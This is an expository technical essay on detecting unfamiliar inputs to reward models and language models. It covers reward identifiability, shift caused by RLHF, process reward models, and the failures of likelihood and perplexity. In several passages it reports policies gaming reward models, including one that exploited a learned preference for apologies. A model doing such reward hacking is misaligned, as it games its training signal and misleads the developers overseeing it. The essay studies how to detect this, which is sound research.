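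The roast chicken recipe would pass any detector that checks the prompt and the response separately, since the data contain many examples of both. Only the combination is rare, so $p(x,y)$ is far below $p(x)\,p(y)$. Reward models make mistakes on such inputs. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows an off-topic reply that deserved a low score but that one of the paper's reward models scored above average.

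The two pancake recipes look familiar one at a time. To see why comparing them is new, take the scalar head to be linear, so that $r(x,y) = w^{\top}\phi(x,y) + b$. Then

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = w^{\top}\big(\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big)$$

For given features, the comparisons constrain $w$ only along directions where the compared responses differed. If correct and faulty recipes never differed in fluffiness, the data do not determine how much weight to give fluffiness. A detector for contrasts would have to examine which directions these differences cover as well as where the responses lie.

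Measures of shift can miss contrasts altogether. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, bound a reward model's error in a target domain by its error in the source domain plus a distance between the two:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average probability that the model gives to the wrong response winning, $K$ limits how fast the reward can change, and $W_1$ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution of prompts and single responses into the other. For example, four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, ordered from best to worst, might have rewards of 3, 3, 0 and 0. If the source data compare A with C and B with D, the error is 0.05. If the target data compare A with B and C with D, it is 0.5. Both domains use each response equally often, so $W_1$ is zero and the bound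 would cap the target error at 0.05. The bound can therefore hold only if both domains choose their pairs the same way.

Some changes do not appear in the text. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) counts the annotation protocol as part of a preference domain, along with prompts, response styles and quirks of the dataset. If the cookery site tells its judges to start favouring cheap ingredients, the right scores change but the recipes do not, so a detector that reads recipes cannot pick up the change.

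### What comparisons leave open

Take any reward model $r$ and any function $c$ of the prompt alone, and define $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley-Terry model computes the preference probability from this difference alone, so $r$ and $r'$ predict the same preferences and have the same training loss on any such dataset, however large. Adding one constant to every reward is the special case where $c(x)$ is the same for all prompts.

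In the general case, a reward is even harder to interpret on its own. Suppose two pancake recipes have rewards of 2 and 1, and two soup recipes have rewards of 0 and −1. In each pair, the first recipe has a 73% chance of winning. Adding 5 to both soup rewards gives 5 and 4, which leaves that chance at 73%, but now the worse soup outscores the better pancakes. Comparing soups only with soups and pancakes only with pancakes can't show which set of rewards is right.

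The main use of a reward model doesn't settle it either. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

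Adding $c(x)$ multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, therefore treats rewards that differ only by such a term as equivalent.

A trained reward model still gives scores at particular levels, which come from its starting weights and from the features that prompts share. Much of its output has this origin. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, which used more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for the average chatbot. In preference data, a response typically appears in one comparison. If each response had a score that could be set independently, the data would fix only the gap within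 each pair, and everything else a reward model outputs is generalisation from features.

Suppose a pancake recipe scores 7 and the model's rewards on its training data rarely exceed 4. Another network with the same loss could score the recipe −3, so the 7 alone is not evidence that the recipe is excellent or that it is better than a soup recipe with a 5. It is evidence of unfamiliarity only if this network's reward levels happen to track familiarity. Comparing rewards within a prompt is safer, because $c(x)$ cancels and the difference has a definite meaning. If the site samples 200 other pancake recipes and the original scores at least 3 higher than each, the model predicts that a judge would prefer the original to any one of them at least 95% of the time, though that prediction may be wrong.

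Developers can fix the levels by convention. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the pair's midpoint towards zero. They need this because they take the minimum or median of rewards from several models, which is meaningless if each model has its own levels. But zero then means roughly the average for the responses compared on that prompt, so a pair of terrible recipes and a pair of superb ones both centre on zero.

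Comparisons across prompts provide information about reward levels. If a judge compares a pancake recipe with a soup recipe, the difference in rewards contains $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$, which does not cancel. With enough comparisons to link all the prompts, only one overall constant remains undetermined. Sun, Shen and Ton find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, though comparing across prompts requires a criterion for ranking responses to different requests.

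### Classifiers have the same freedom

The preference loss does not fix the level of the reward, but this alone doesn't show that a detector based on that level will fail. The training loss of an image classifier does not fix the level of the energy score either, yet the score often detects out-of-distribution images. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes this as one extra degree of freedom in the softmax, and *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses that freedom to define a density over inputs, with the same formula as the energy score.

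The training loss constrains more of a classifier's output. With ten logits for one picture, it constrains nine differences, and maximum softmax probability depends only on those. A single response has only one reward, so there is no difference to constrain. Two responses give one difference, but a small one may only mean that they are about equally good. LeVine and colleagues compute an energy from a pair of rewards. This energy falls by exactly $c(x)$ when both rewards rise by that amount, so only experiments can show whether it tracks familiarity.

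### Shift that training produces

An image classifier's logits usually don't affect which photographs it receives, but a reward model's scores during RLHF do affect which responses it receives, because the policy generating them is trained to raise those scores. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting shift in responses as exponential tilting. Under the best policy, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

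Optimizing against the reward model can make rare errors common. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses has a flaw that the reward model overrates by 5 points, and responses otherwise score about the same. Flawed responses then make up 13% of the best policy's output with $\beta = 1$, and 96% with $\beta = 0.5$. The flaw would appear in only about one in 500 held-out comparisons between the reference policy's responses, too few to noticeably lower the reward model's measured accuracy.

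More preference data from the original policy may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that no available reward model matches human preferences exactly, so training finds the best compromise for the responses in the data. Once the policy has moved, a different compromise would be better, even with unlimited data. Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives each one a weight

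$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{new}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

so that pairs the current policy is likely to write count for more. Retraining the reward model this way improved the final policy on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without any new labels. The method still depends on having relevant comparisons. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, a comparison between two flawed responses would get a weight of about 915,000, but only one comparison in a million is of that kind.

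The usual safeguard is the KL term. *Direct Preference Optimization* justifies it as keeping the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the preference data generally come from a different model than the one the policy starts from, so staying close to the starting model does not guarantee staying close to the data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training, meant to keep a policy close to its reference, increased reward hacking during later online training.

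Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how loosely the data constrain rewards on a policy's output. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On summarization, the largest models agreed with held-out judgements about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Some disagreement is inevitable, since the top few outputs may be nearly equal. But the models' rankings also became less similar as RLHF continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

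In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found a simple version of the problem in a toy world with two rooms. The agent that produced the data mostly stayed in one room, and single reward networks sometimes gave spuriously high rewards in the other. Some new agents trained on these rewards did substantially better than the original agent, but almost as many did substantially worse.

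### A brilliant response and a hacked one

A response better than any in the data is also OOD. Developers hope for such responses, so a rule that treats every unfamiliar response as suspect needs testing on them as well as on reward hacking.

Suppose someone asks the cookery site for a birthday cake for a child with an egg allergy, and mentions that it will have marshmallows on top. Every response in the data gives an egg-free cake recipe, some good and some bad. One new response gives a good recipe and adds that some marshmallows contain egg white. Another consists mostly of apologies. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. If both new responses get a reward of 6, while rewards in the data for this prompt range from −2 to 2, a good OOD detector flags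 both.

Both rewards are untrustworthy in the sense that the data give them little support, but only the reward for the apologies is too high. The flag is therefore a good reason to have a person read both responses, but not to lower both rewards.

Some methods do mark them down. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for atypical responses before choosing the best of several, on the assumption that good responses look typical. The marshmallow warning is a good response that doesn't. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue that a single reward gives no principled measure of uncertainty and should be replaced by a distribution of possible rewards. Their cautious version reduces that distribution to one score, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$. With $\beta = 1$ and equal chances that the true reward is 6 or 0, the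 score is 0.69, so a response whose reward is known to be 1 ranks higher. That is a defensible attitude to risk, but it treats the warning and the apologies alike whenever their rewards are equally uncertain.

How much such caution hinders training depends on how much of the training involves very good responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that errors in scoring these responses dominate the outcome. In their simplified model, rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would draw 63% of its responses from the top tenth by predicted reward and less than 0.01% from the bottom tenth. They also tested scoring by rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks. Scoring with the initial rubrics identified the better of two responses 66% of the time when a weaker model wrote the responses, but only 40% when a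 stronger model did. Ties counted as errors, and good responses tie easily, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the drop. The drop does suggest that scores are least reliable for the kind of responses that optimisation favours.

Unfamiliar inputs reduce accuracy by widely varying amounts, depending partly on the type of reward model. When Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on English questions and answers and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, accuracy was between 0 and 9 points below that of models trained in the target language. Lin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with rewards derived from policies trained by direct preference optimization. Accuracy on familiar data was about equal, but the ordinary reward models did better in more than 90% of the comparisons on OOD data. A hacked response can also be familiar, since a reward model can learn to overrate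 apologies from apologies in its own training data.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores partial solutions, usually after each step of a chain of reasoning. Lambert describes a version that learns from labels for whether each step is correct. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, study one that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. A policy continues each partial solution $c$ several times, and the label for $c$ is the share of continuations that end correctly. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, the score has an absolute scale, so 0.8 is meant to be an 80% chance of success.

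But the chance of success depends on who finishes the solution. Let $q^{\pi}(c)$ be the chance that policy $\pi$ succeeds from $c$, with $\pi_1$ the policy that produced the labels and $\pi_2$ the one now in use. Qiao and colleagues split the error into two parts:

$$r(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c) = \underbrace{r(c) - q^{\pi_1}(c)}_{\text{error of the reward model}} + \underbrace{q^{\pi_1}(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c)}_{\text{change of policy}}$$

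Suppose the score is 0.8, the old policy succeeds 75% of the time, and the new one succeeds 40% of the time. Of the total error of 0.4, 0.05 comes from the reward model and 0.35 from the change of policy. A detector whose only inputs are the problem and the partial solution cannot detect the 0.35, because the score would be far too high for the weaker policy even if the text came straight from the training set.

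Qiao and colleagues looked for both parts in visual mathematics problems. With the labelling policy unchanged, errors centred on zero for problems from a familiar source and were substantially larger for a geometry dataset held out of training. When a weaker policy finished the solutions, the scores were too high on average even for familiar problems, and more so for unfamiliar ones. The familiar problems give clearer evidence of a policy effect, because on the unfamiliar ones the reward model's own error probably grew too, and the experiment did not measure the two parts separately.

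Their correction combines several reward heads and gives more weight to those with lower scores. Together with a step that favours the more reliable heads, it cut the average Brier score (the mean squared gap between predicted and observed success) from 0.209 to 0.173. But the reweighting can lower a score only where the heads disagree. If they all predict 0.8, the combined score stays at 0.8, even if the new policy succeeds only 40% of the time.

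If the new policy is stronger than the old one, the error changes sign, and even a perfect model of the old policy's chances of success would give scores that are too low. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) raises this concern about steps from which a weak policy usually fails. In its tests, reward models trained on a weaker model's solutions still helped choose among a stronger model's solutions, though with some reward hacking.

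Labels for whether each step is correct avoid the policy term, because a step's correctness does not depend on which model continues the solution. Other shifts remain, and *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) divides them into those caused by harder questions and those caused by steps written by different models. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested a process reward model on 224 science and mathematics questions from exams published after its pretraining data was collected, and it still outperformed a model trained only on final answers.

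## Likelihood and perplexity as measures of familiarity

A generative model gives every possible input a probability or, for continuous data such as images, a probability density. This suggests a detector that needs neither classes nor labels. It uses the score

$$s(x) = -\log p(x)$$

and flags inputs to which the model gives little probability. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, and it assumes that a model gives familiar inputs more probability than unfamiliar ones. For text, researchers usually average over the $T$ tokens and report the perplexity:

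$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A model that gives every token of a text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text. For some pairs of datasets, image models give unfamiliar inputs more probability than familiar ones, which casts doubt on likelihood as a measure of familiarity.

### The house-number result

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known failure. The researchers trained Glow, an image model that computes exact densities, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They measured bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. The model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers,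 which averaged 2.39 bits per dimension, than to held-out CIFAR-10 images, which averaged 3.46. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothes. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. The reversal was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, as it should.

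This makes the detector worse than guessing. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for Glow on the same pair of datasets. Reversing the score would fix this case but make detection worse on others, since the unreversed score separated random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly and did slightly better than chance on traffic signs.

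### How a perfect model can fail

Likelihood can fail even when the model is exactly right. Let the reference distribution be a standard normal in 1,000 dimensions, and let the model be that same distribution. The log density of a point is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2 - 500\log 2\pi$$

For the model's own draws, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1, so the first term averages −500. If OOD inputs come from a normal distribution with the same mean and half the standard deviation, their squares average 0.25 and the first term averages −125. The OOD inputs therefore score about 375 nats higher (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). The scores of the model's own draws have a standard deviation of about 22 nats, so practically every OOD input has a higher likelihood than every familiar one, and the AUROC is essentially zero.

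Yet the model would almost never produce such an input. Its samples lie close to a shell at a distance of about 31.6 from the centre, and the OOD inputs lie at about half that distance. The density there is around $10^{163}$ times as high, but a shell of half the radius has around $10^{301}$ times less volume. The probability of landing in a region depends on both density and volume, and here the difference in volume is far larger.

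### Four explanations

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that something similar happens with photographs. Other researchers offered different explanations, which suggest different fixes.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | Density is highest where almost no data lie | Even a perfect model fails, but OOD inputs have unusual likelihoods | Flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low |
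| Input complexity | Simple images are easy to predict, whatever they show | Likelihood falls as compressed file size rises | Subtract the compressed size |
| Entropy | Varied data spread probability thinly | The less varied dataset of a pair gets the higher likelihood | Compare with the likelihood under a second model |
| Estimation error | The model gives probability to images that should get none | A good enough model succeeds | Change the model or its training |

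The typicality test compares the average negative log-likelihood of a batch with the average on the training data, and flags the batch if the two differ too much in either direction. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, and wrongly flagged about 1% of familiar batches. Most detectors must judge one input at a time, which is harder. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tried a two-sided test on single images, using a different model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 0.16 to 0.69 on house numbers but fell from 0.88 to 0.77 on photographs of celebrities. A two-sided test also cannot separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when their likelihoods coincide. Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow, trained on celebrity faces, gave faces and CIFAR-10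 images almost the same range of likelihoods.

The problem also occurs in models simpler than deep networks. Wang and colleagues fitted an ordinary multivariate normal distribution to CIFAR-10, and when they used its likelihood to detect images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.02.

To test the complexity explanation, Serrà and colleagues took images of random noise and made them progressively simpler by averaging neighbouring pixels. The likelihood rose at each step. Across datasets, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Their corrected score is

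$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed size, with both terms in bits per dimension. It raised Glow's AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. The correction was less impressive on harder pairs. With another model, PixelCNN++, it moved the AUROC on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, only from 0.526 to 0.535. Glow's corrected score did better there, at 0.736, but it also gave 0.618 on CIFAR-10's own test images. The comparison was with the training images, so some of the apparent success may come from the model having fitted those particular pictures.

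Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity. If inputs come from a distribution $Q$, their average log-likelihood under a model $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,p) - H(Q)$$

The first term is the KL divergence from the model, which is what a detector should measure. The second is the entropy of the inputs, which measures how varied they are and does not depend on the model. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the familiar inputs have a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 1,419 nats, while the OOD inputs have a divergence of 318 and an entropy of 726. The OOD inputs' entropy is lower by 693, which outweighs their divergence of 318 and gives them the same advantage of 375.

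Estimation error differs from the other explanations because it attributes the failure to the trained model rather than to likelihood itself. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the typicality explanation treats a house number as a possible, though extremely rare, draw from the distribution behind CIFAR-10. They think it more plausible that the two kinds of image do not overlap at all. If so, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density, and likelihood alone would detect every one.

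A model can assign OOD images higher probability than familiar ones and still score very well on the usual measures. To adapt their example, suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 100 OOD images that never occur. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the OOD images, spread evenly, each OOD image becomes about 100 times as probable as a familiar one. Yet the average loss on familiar images rises only from 13.82 to 13.83 nats, and 99% of the model's samples are still familiar images.

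They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for a long series of flips leaves out the sequence of all heads. Replacing one of the typical sequences with all heads gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't be the reason for calling all heads OOD.

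Other papers try to explain why image models can assign high likelihood to out-of-distribution images. According to Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, models like Glow learn more about how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in any photograph, than about what the picture shows. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute the problem to the single normal distribution from which such models usually build their images. In a small artificial example with data in two separate clusters, a model built from one normal distribution gave the data an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and outliers −4.87. With two normal distributions, the outliers fell to −40.11. But models built from a single normal distribution still failed on real images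 when the training data came from only one class of clothing, so separate clusters do not fully explain the problem.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) makes a similar point using a badly chosen model whose most likely value is very unusual in the real data. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) comes closer to the typicality view. It attributes the high likelihoods to inputs that can vary in only a few directions, because a model can have high density but little total probability around them. Its detector therefore adds a second threshold on the estimated number of directions.

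These accounts conflict less than the papers sometimes suggest. The entropy identity holds for any model, and compressed size is a rough version of entropy for a single input. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that if CIFAR-10 and house numbers don't overlap, a perfect model would have an infinite divergence on house numbers, so poor fit is probably part of the problem. The main disagreement is over whether a perfect model of photographs would fail, which can't be tested because no one has such a model.

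### What changes when the input is text

The entropy identity also holds for text, so a language model should tend to give high likelihood to unvaried material, such as form letters, even when the reference data contained nothing like it. There must also be some estimation error, because a softmax never gives any string a probability of exactly zero.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite work by Le Lan and Dinh showing that detection by density depends on how the data are represented. A transformation that stretches some regions more than others can change how inputs rank by density. This objection to image densities does not apply to language models, because they assign probabilities to texts, and these stay the same under any one-to-one re-encoding.

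But text brings a problem that image benchmarks avoid by resizing every picture to the same dimensions. The log-likelihood of a text is a sum with one term per token, and no term is above zero. Each extra token lowers the total unless the model was certain of it. Suppose somebody fine-tunes a language model on newsgroup posts (all the figures in this table are invented):

| Text | Tokens | Log-likelihood, base model | Log-likelihood, fine-tuned model | Perplexity, fine-tuned model |
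|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long newsgroup post | 300 | −960 | −840 | 16 |
| Short newsgroup post | 12 | −48 | −43.2 | 37 |
| Sentence from a film review | 12 | −54 | −56.4 | 110 |

The sentence from the film review has a log-likelihood of −56.4 and the long post has one of −840, so likelihood ranks the sentence as far more familiar. The sentence scores higher because it has only 12 tokens, even though the fine-tuned model predicts them much less well on average. Perplexity adjusts for length, so it correctly ranks the post as more familiar.

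Averaging doesn't completely remove the effect of length. The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict because the model has little context, and they make up a larger share of a short text. This is why the short post in the example has more than twice the perplexity of the long one. Averages over fewer tokens are also noisier. If the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 3 nats, and the tokens are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.87 nats over 12 tokens and 0.17 over 300. An error of 0.87 nats multiplies or divides the perplexity by 2.4.

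An average can also hide a strange passage. Suppose the long post contains 12 garbled tokens that each have a negative log-likelihood of 9 nats, while the other 288 have the usual 2.8. Its perplexity rises only from 16 to 21, well below that of the ordinary short post. An operator who cares about such passages may find the highest average over any short stretch of text more useful than the average over all of it.

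### Newsgroup posts against film reviews

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, who proposed the likelihood ratio between a base model and its fine-tuned version, saw something close to this invented example in their experiments. The table shows their AUROCs for Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The newsgroup posts come from the public dataset 20 Newsgroups.

| Reference | OOD texts | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
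|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Image captions (Multi30K) | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Pairs of sentences (MNLI) | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Short passages, each with a claim (RTE) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant | Requests written to be out of place (ROSTD) | 0.960 | 0.994 |
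| Requests to an assistant | Two held-out kinds of request (SNIPS) | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests to an assistant | Unsupported requests (CLINC150) | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam (SMS) | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary emails | Spam (Enron) | 0.721 | 0.991 |

Zhang and colleagues compare the very low figures to the house-number result, but the two experiments probably took likelihoods from different kinds of model. Nalisnick and colleagues used a model trained on the reference data. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the likelihood column comes from the base model, before any fine-tuning on newsgroup posts. If their code follows the notation, these rows do not show how well a fine-tuned model's likelihood would have worked.

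It would probably have failed too. In the invented example, fine-tuning raised the long post's log-likelihood by 120 nats, but it had started about 900 nats below the film review's.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to length, because newsgroup posts are much longer than most of the OOD texts. They did not test this, although they could easily have done so by cutting every text to the same number of tokens. Their other results do support the explanation. The five AUROCs in the newsgroup rows rise with the usual length of the OOD texts, from captions of about a dozen words to film reviews of about 200. When both the reference and the OOD texts are short requests, the reversal disappears and likelihood has an AUROC of at least 0.82.

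Length may also make the likelihood ratio look better at detection than it is, because the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens too. In the invented example, it is −120 for the long post, −4.8 for the short post and +2.4 for the film review. The order is right, but most of the gap between the long post and the review comes from the post's length. The short post is much closer to being flagged, although it comes from the same source as the long post. The result on full film reviews is more convincing than the four above it because those reviews are closer in length to the posts.

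These far-OOD tests are also fairly easy. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports near-perfect detection using distances between a pretrained model's features, without fine-tuning. Even the maximum softmax probability of a newsgroup classifier reached 0.98 on SST-2. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a test based on simple correlations between pixel values could often distinguish the standard image datasets. A perfect score on such benchmarks can therefore come from a superficial difference between two datasets.

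### The ratio as a test against an alternative

With a low likelihood, the only comparison is with other inputs. A likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the same input. Written token by token, the score is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{ft}}(x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ft}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$, and "ft" for fine-tuned. An unusual surname is hard for both models to predict, so its cost mostly cancels. What remains is the effect of the fine-tuning data. A positive total means that the text is more probable as general language than as an example of the reference data.

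A ratio requires the user to choose an alternative explicitly, but every score works better against some alternatives than others. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no score can detect every kind of OOD input, even if it uses a perfect model of the reference distribution. This is because a score gives many different inputs the same value. Suppose a language model gives 100 sentences exactly the same probability. An OOD source that produces only one of them, in place of all 100, leaves the distribution of likelihoods unchanged, so a likelihood test on single sentences cannot detect it.

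The entropy identity shows what the alternative has to do. Let $r$ be the second model. For inputs from $Q$, the average log ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\log\frac{r(x)}{p(x)}\Big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,r)$$

The entropy cancels, leaving the difference between the two divergences. This score is high when OOD inputs are far from $p$ and close to $r$, so $r$ must be broad enough to cover them. If $r$ covers only what $p$ covers, both divergences are large and their difference is a poor measure of familiarity.

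Breadth alone is not enough, however. In the 1,000-dimensional normal example, an alternative with twice the standard deviation is broader than the model but gives even less of its probability to the region near the centre, where the OOD inputs lie. The ratio therefore still ranks the OOD inputs as more familiar than the model's own draws, by 281 nats on average. An alternative with half the standard deviation would work almost perfectly. A useful alternative gives the OOD inputs relatively more probability than the model does, and a broad one does this only if it covers inputs of that kind.

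A pretrained language model is a good candidate for the alternative model in a likelihood ratio because most inputs to language models are language. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) found that plain likelihood was not enough to detect out-of-domain requests to a dialogue system and used a ratio instead. According to Zhang and colleagues, its alternative was a small model trained on random combinations of words. When they reran this method on SNIPS, it reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.993 for the ratio with Llama-7B.

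The ratio can do worse than plain likelihood when the alternative suits the OOD texts less well. On spam text messages, plain likelihood scored 0.960 and the ratio 0.866. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deliberate misspellings take spam outside ordinary language. Length could be another reason, since spam messages tend to be longer than ordinary texts, and plain likelihood's bias against long texts would help it flag them. Fine-tuning the alternative on examples of spam raised the ratio's score to 1.000, but this requires collecting spam in advance, so it is no longer detection of unknown inputs.

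The near-OOD results are the best evidence for the ratio, because the in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts are both short requests. The ratio beats plain likelihood on all three datasets. CLINC150 remains difficult, with an AUROC of 0.917 and an FPR95 of 38%. A method that used the labels of the 150 supported kinds of request reached an AUROC of 0.982 on that dataset.

### An earlier negative result

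Jin and colleagues tried the same ratio in 2022 with GPT-2, a much smaller language model, and found that it did worse than their own method. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to model size and the amount of training data. This is plausible, since a stronger base model should be a better stand-in for language in general.

But their experiments don't isolate the effect of model size. They did not rerun the ratio with GPT-2 on their own versions of the datasets, and for SNIPS they had to choose a different split because the earlier paper does not describe its split in detail. Among the models they tested, larger ones were not reliably better. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered the AUROC from 0.917 to 0.915 on CLINC150 and from 0.866 to 0.810 on spam text messages. The advantage over Jin and colleagues' method was modest on two of the three near-OOD datasets (0.994 against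 0.990 and 0.917 against 0.902). There may be a minimum size below which the ratio works badly, but these results don't show where it is.

### When the deployed model is itself general

The ratio suits a company that has fine-tuned a general model for one job. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, because the assistant's pretraining data already include most kinds of text and there is no obviously broader model to compare it with. One could still divide the base model's likelihood by the assistant's, but the result measures whether a text resembles the fine-tuning examples more than it resembles other text. A reasonable request in an unusual format could therefore score as unfamiliar.

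An operator can still choose a narrower reference. For example, a bank's operator could fine-tune a small model on past banking requests and use the base model as the alternative. The ratio would then detect requests that are unusual for the bank. It would not show whether they are unfamiliar to the assistant, which may have learned about them in pretraining.

A reward model outputs a reward rather than token probabilities, so its developers need a separate language model to use likelihood. They could fine-tune one on the responses in the preference data and compare its likelihoods with those of its base version. This would test directly for response shift, but only people with access to the preference data could build the test.

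A compression program could also serve as the alternative, as Serrà and colleagues showed for images. They say that suitable programs should exist for text. But ordinary compressors predict language far less well than a large language model does, so such a ratio may correct for little besides repetition.

Without an alternative, only perplexity remains. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested this case with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied public collection of text. Perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.99 on tweets, 0.90 on texts about Covid and 0.86 on clinical texts, but only 0.65 on posts from the forum 4chan and 0.48 on a set of reports. Its average of 0.78 was better than Mahalanobis distance (0.68) and nearest neighbours (0.65), but worse than the paper's own feature method (0.87). Choosing a threshold would still be difficult, since the average FPR95 was 59%.

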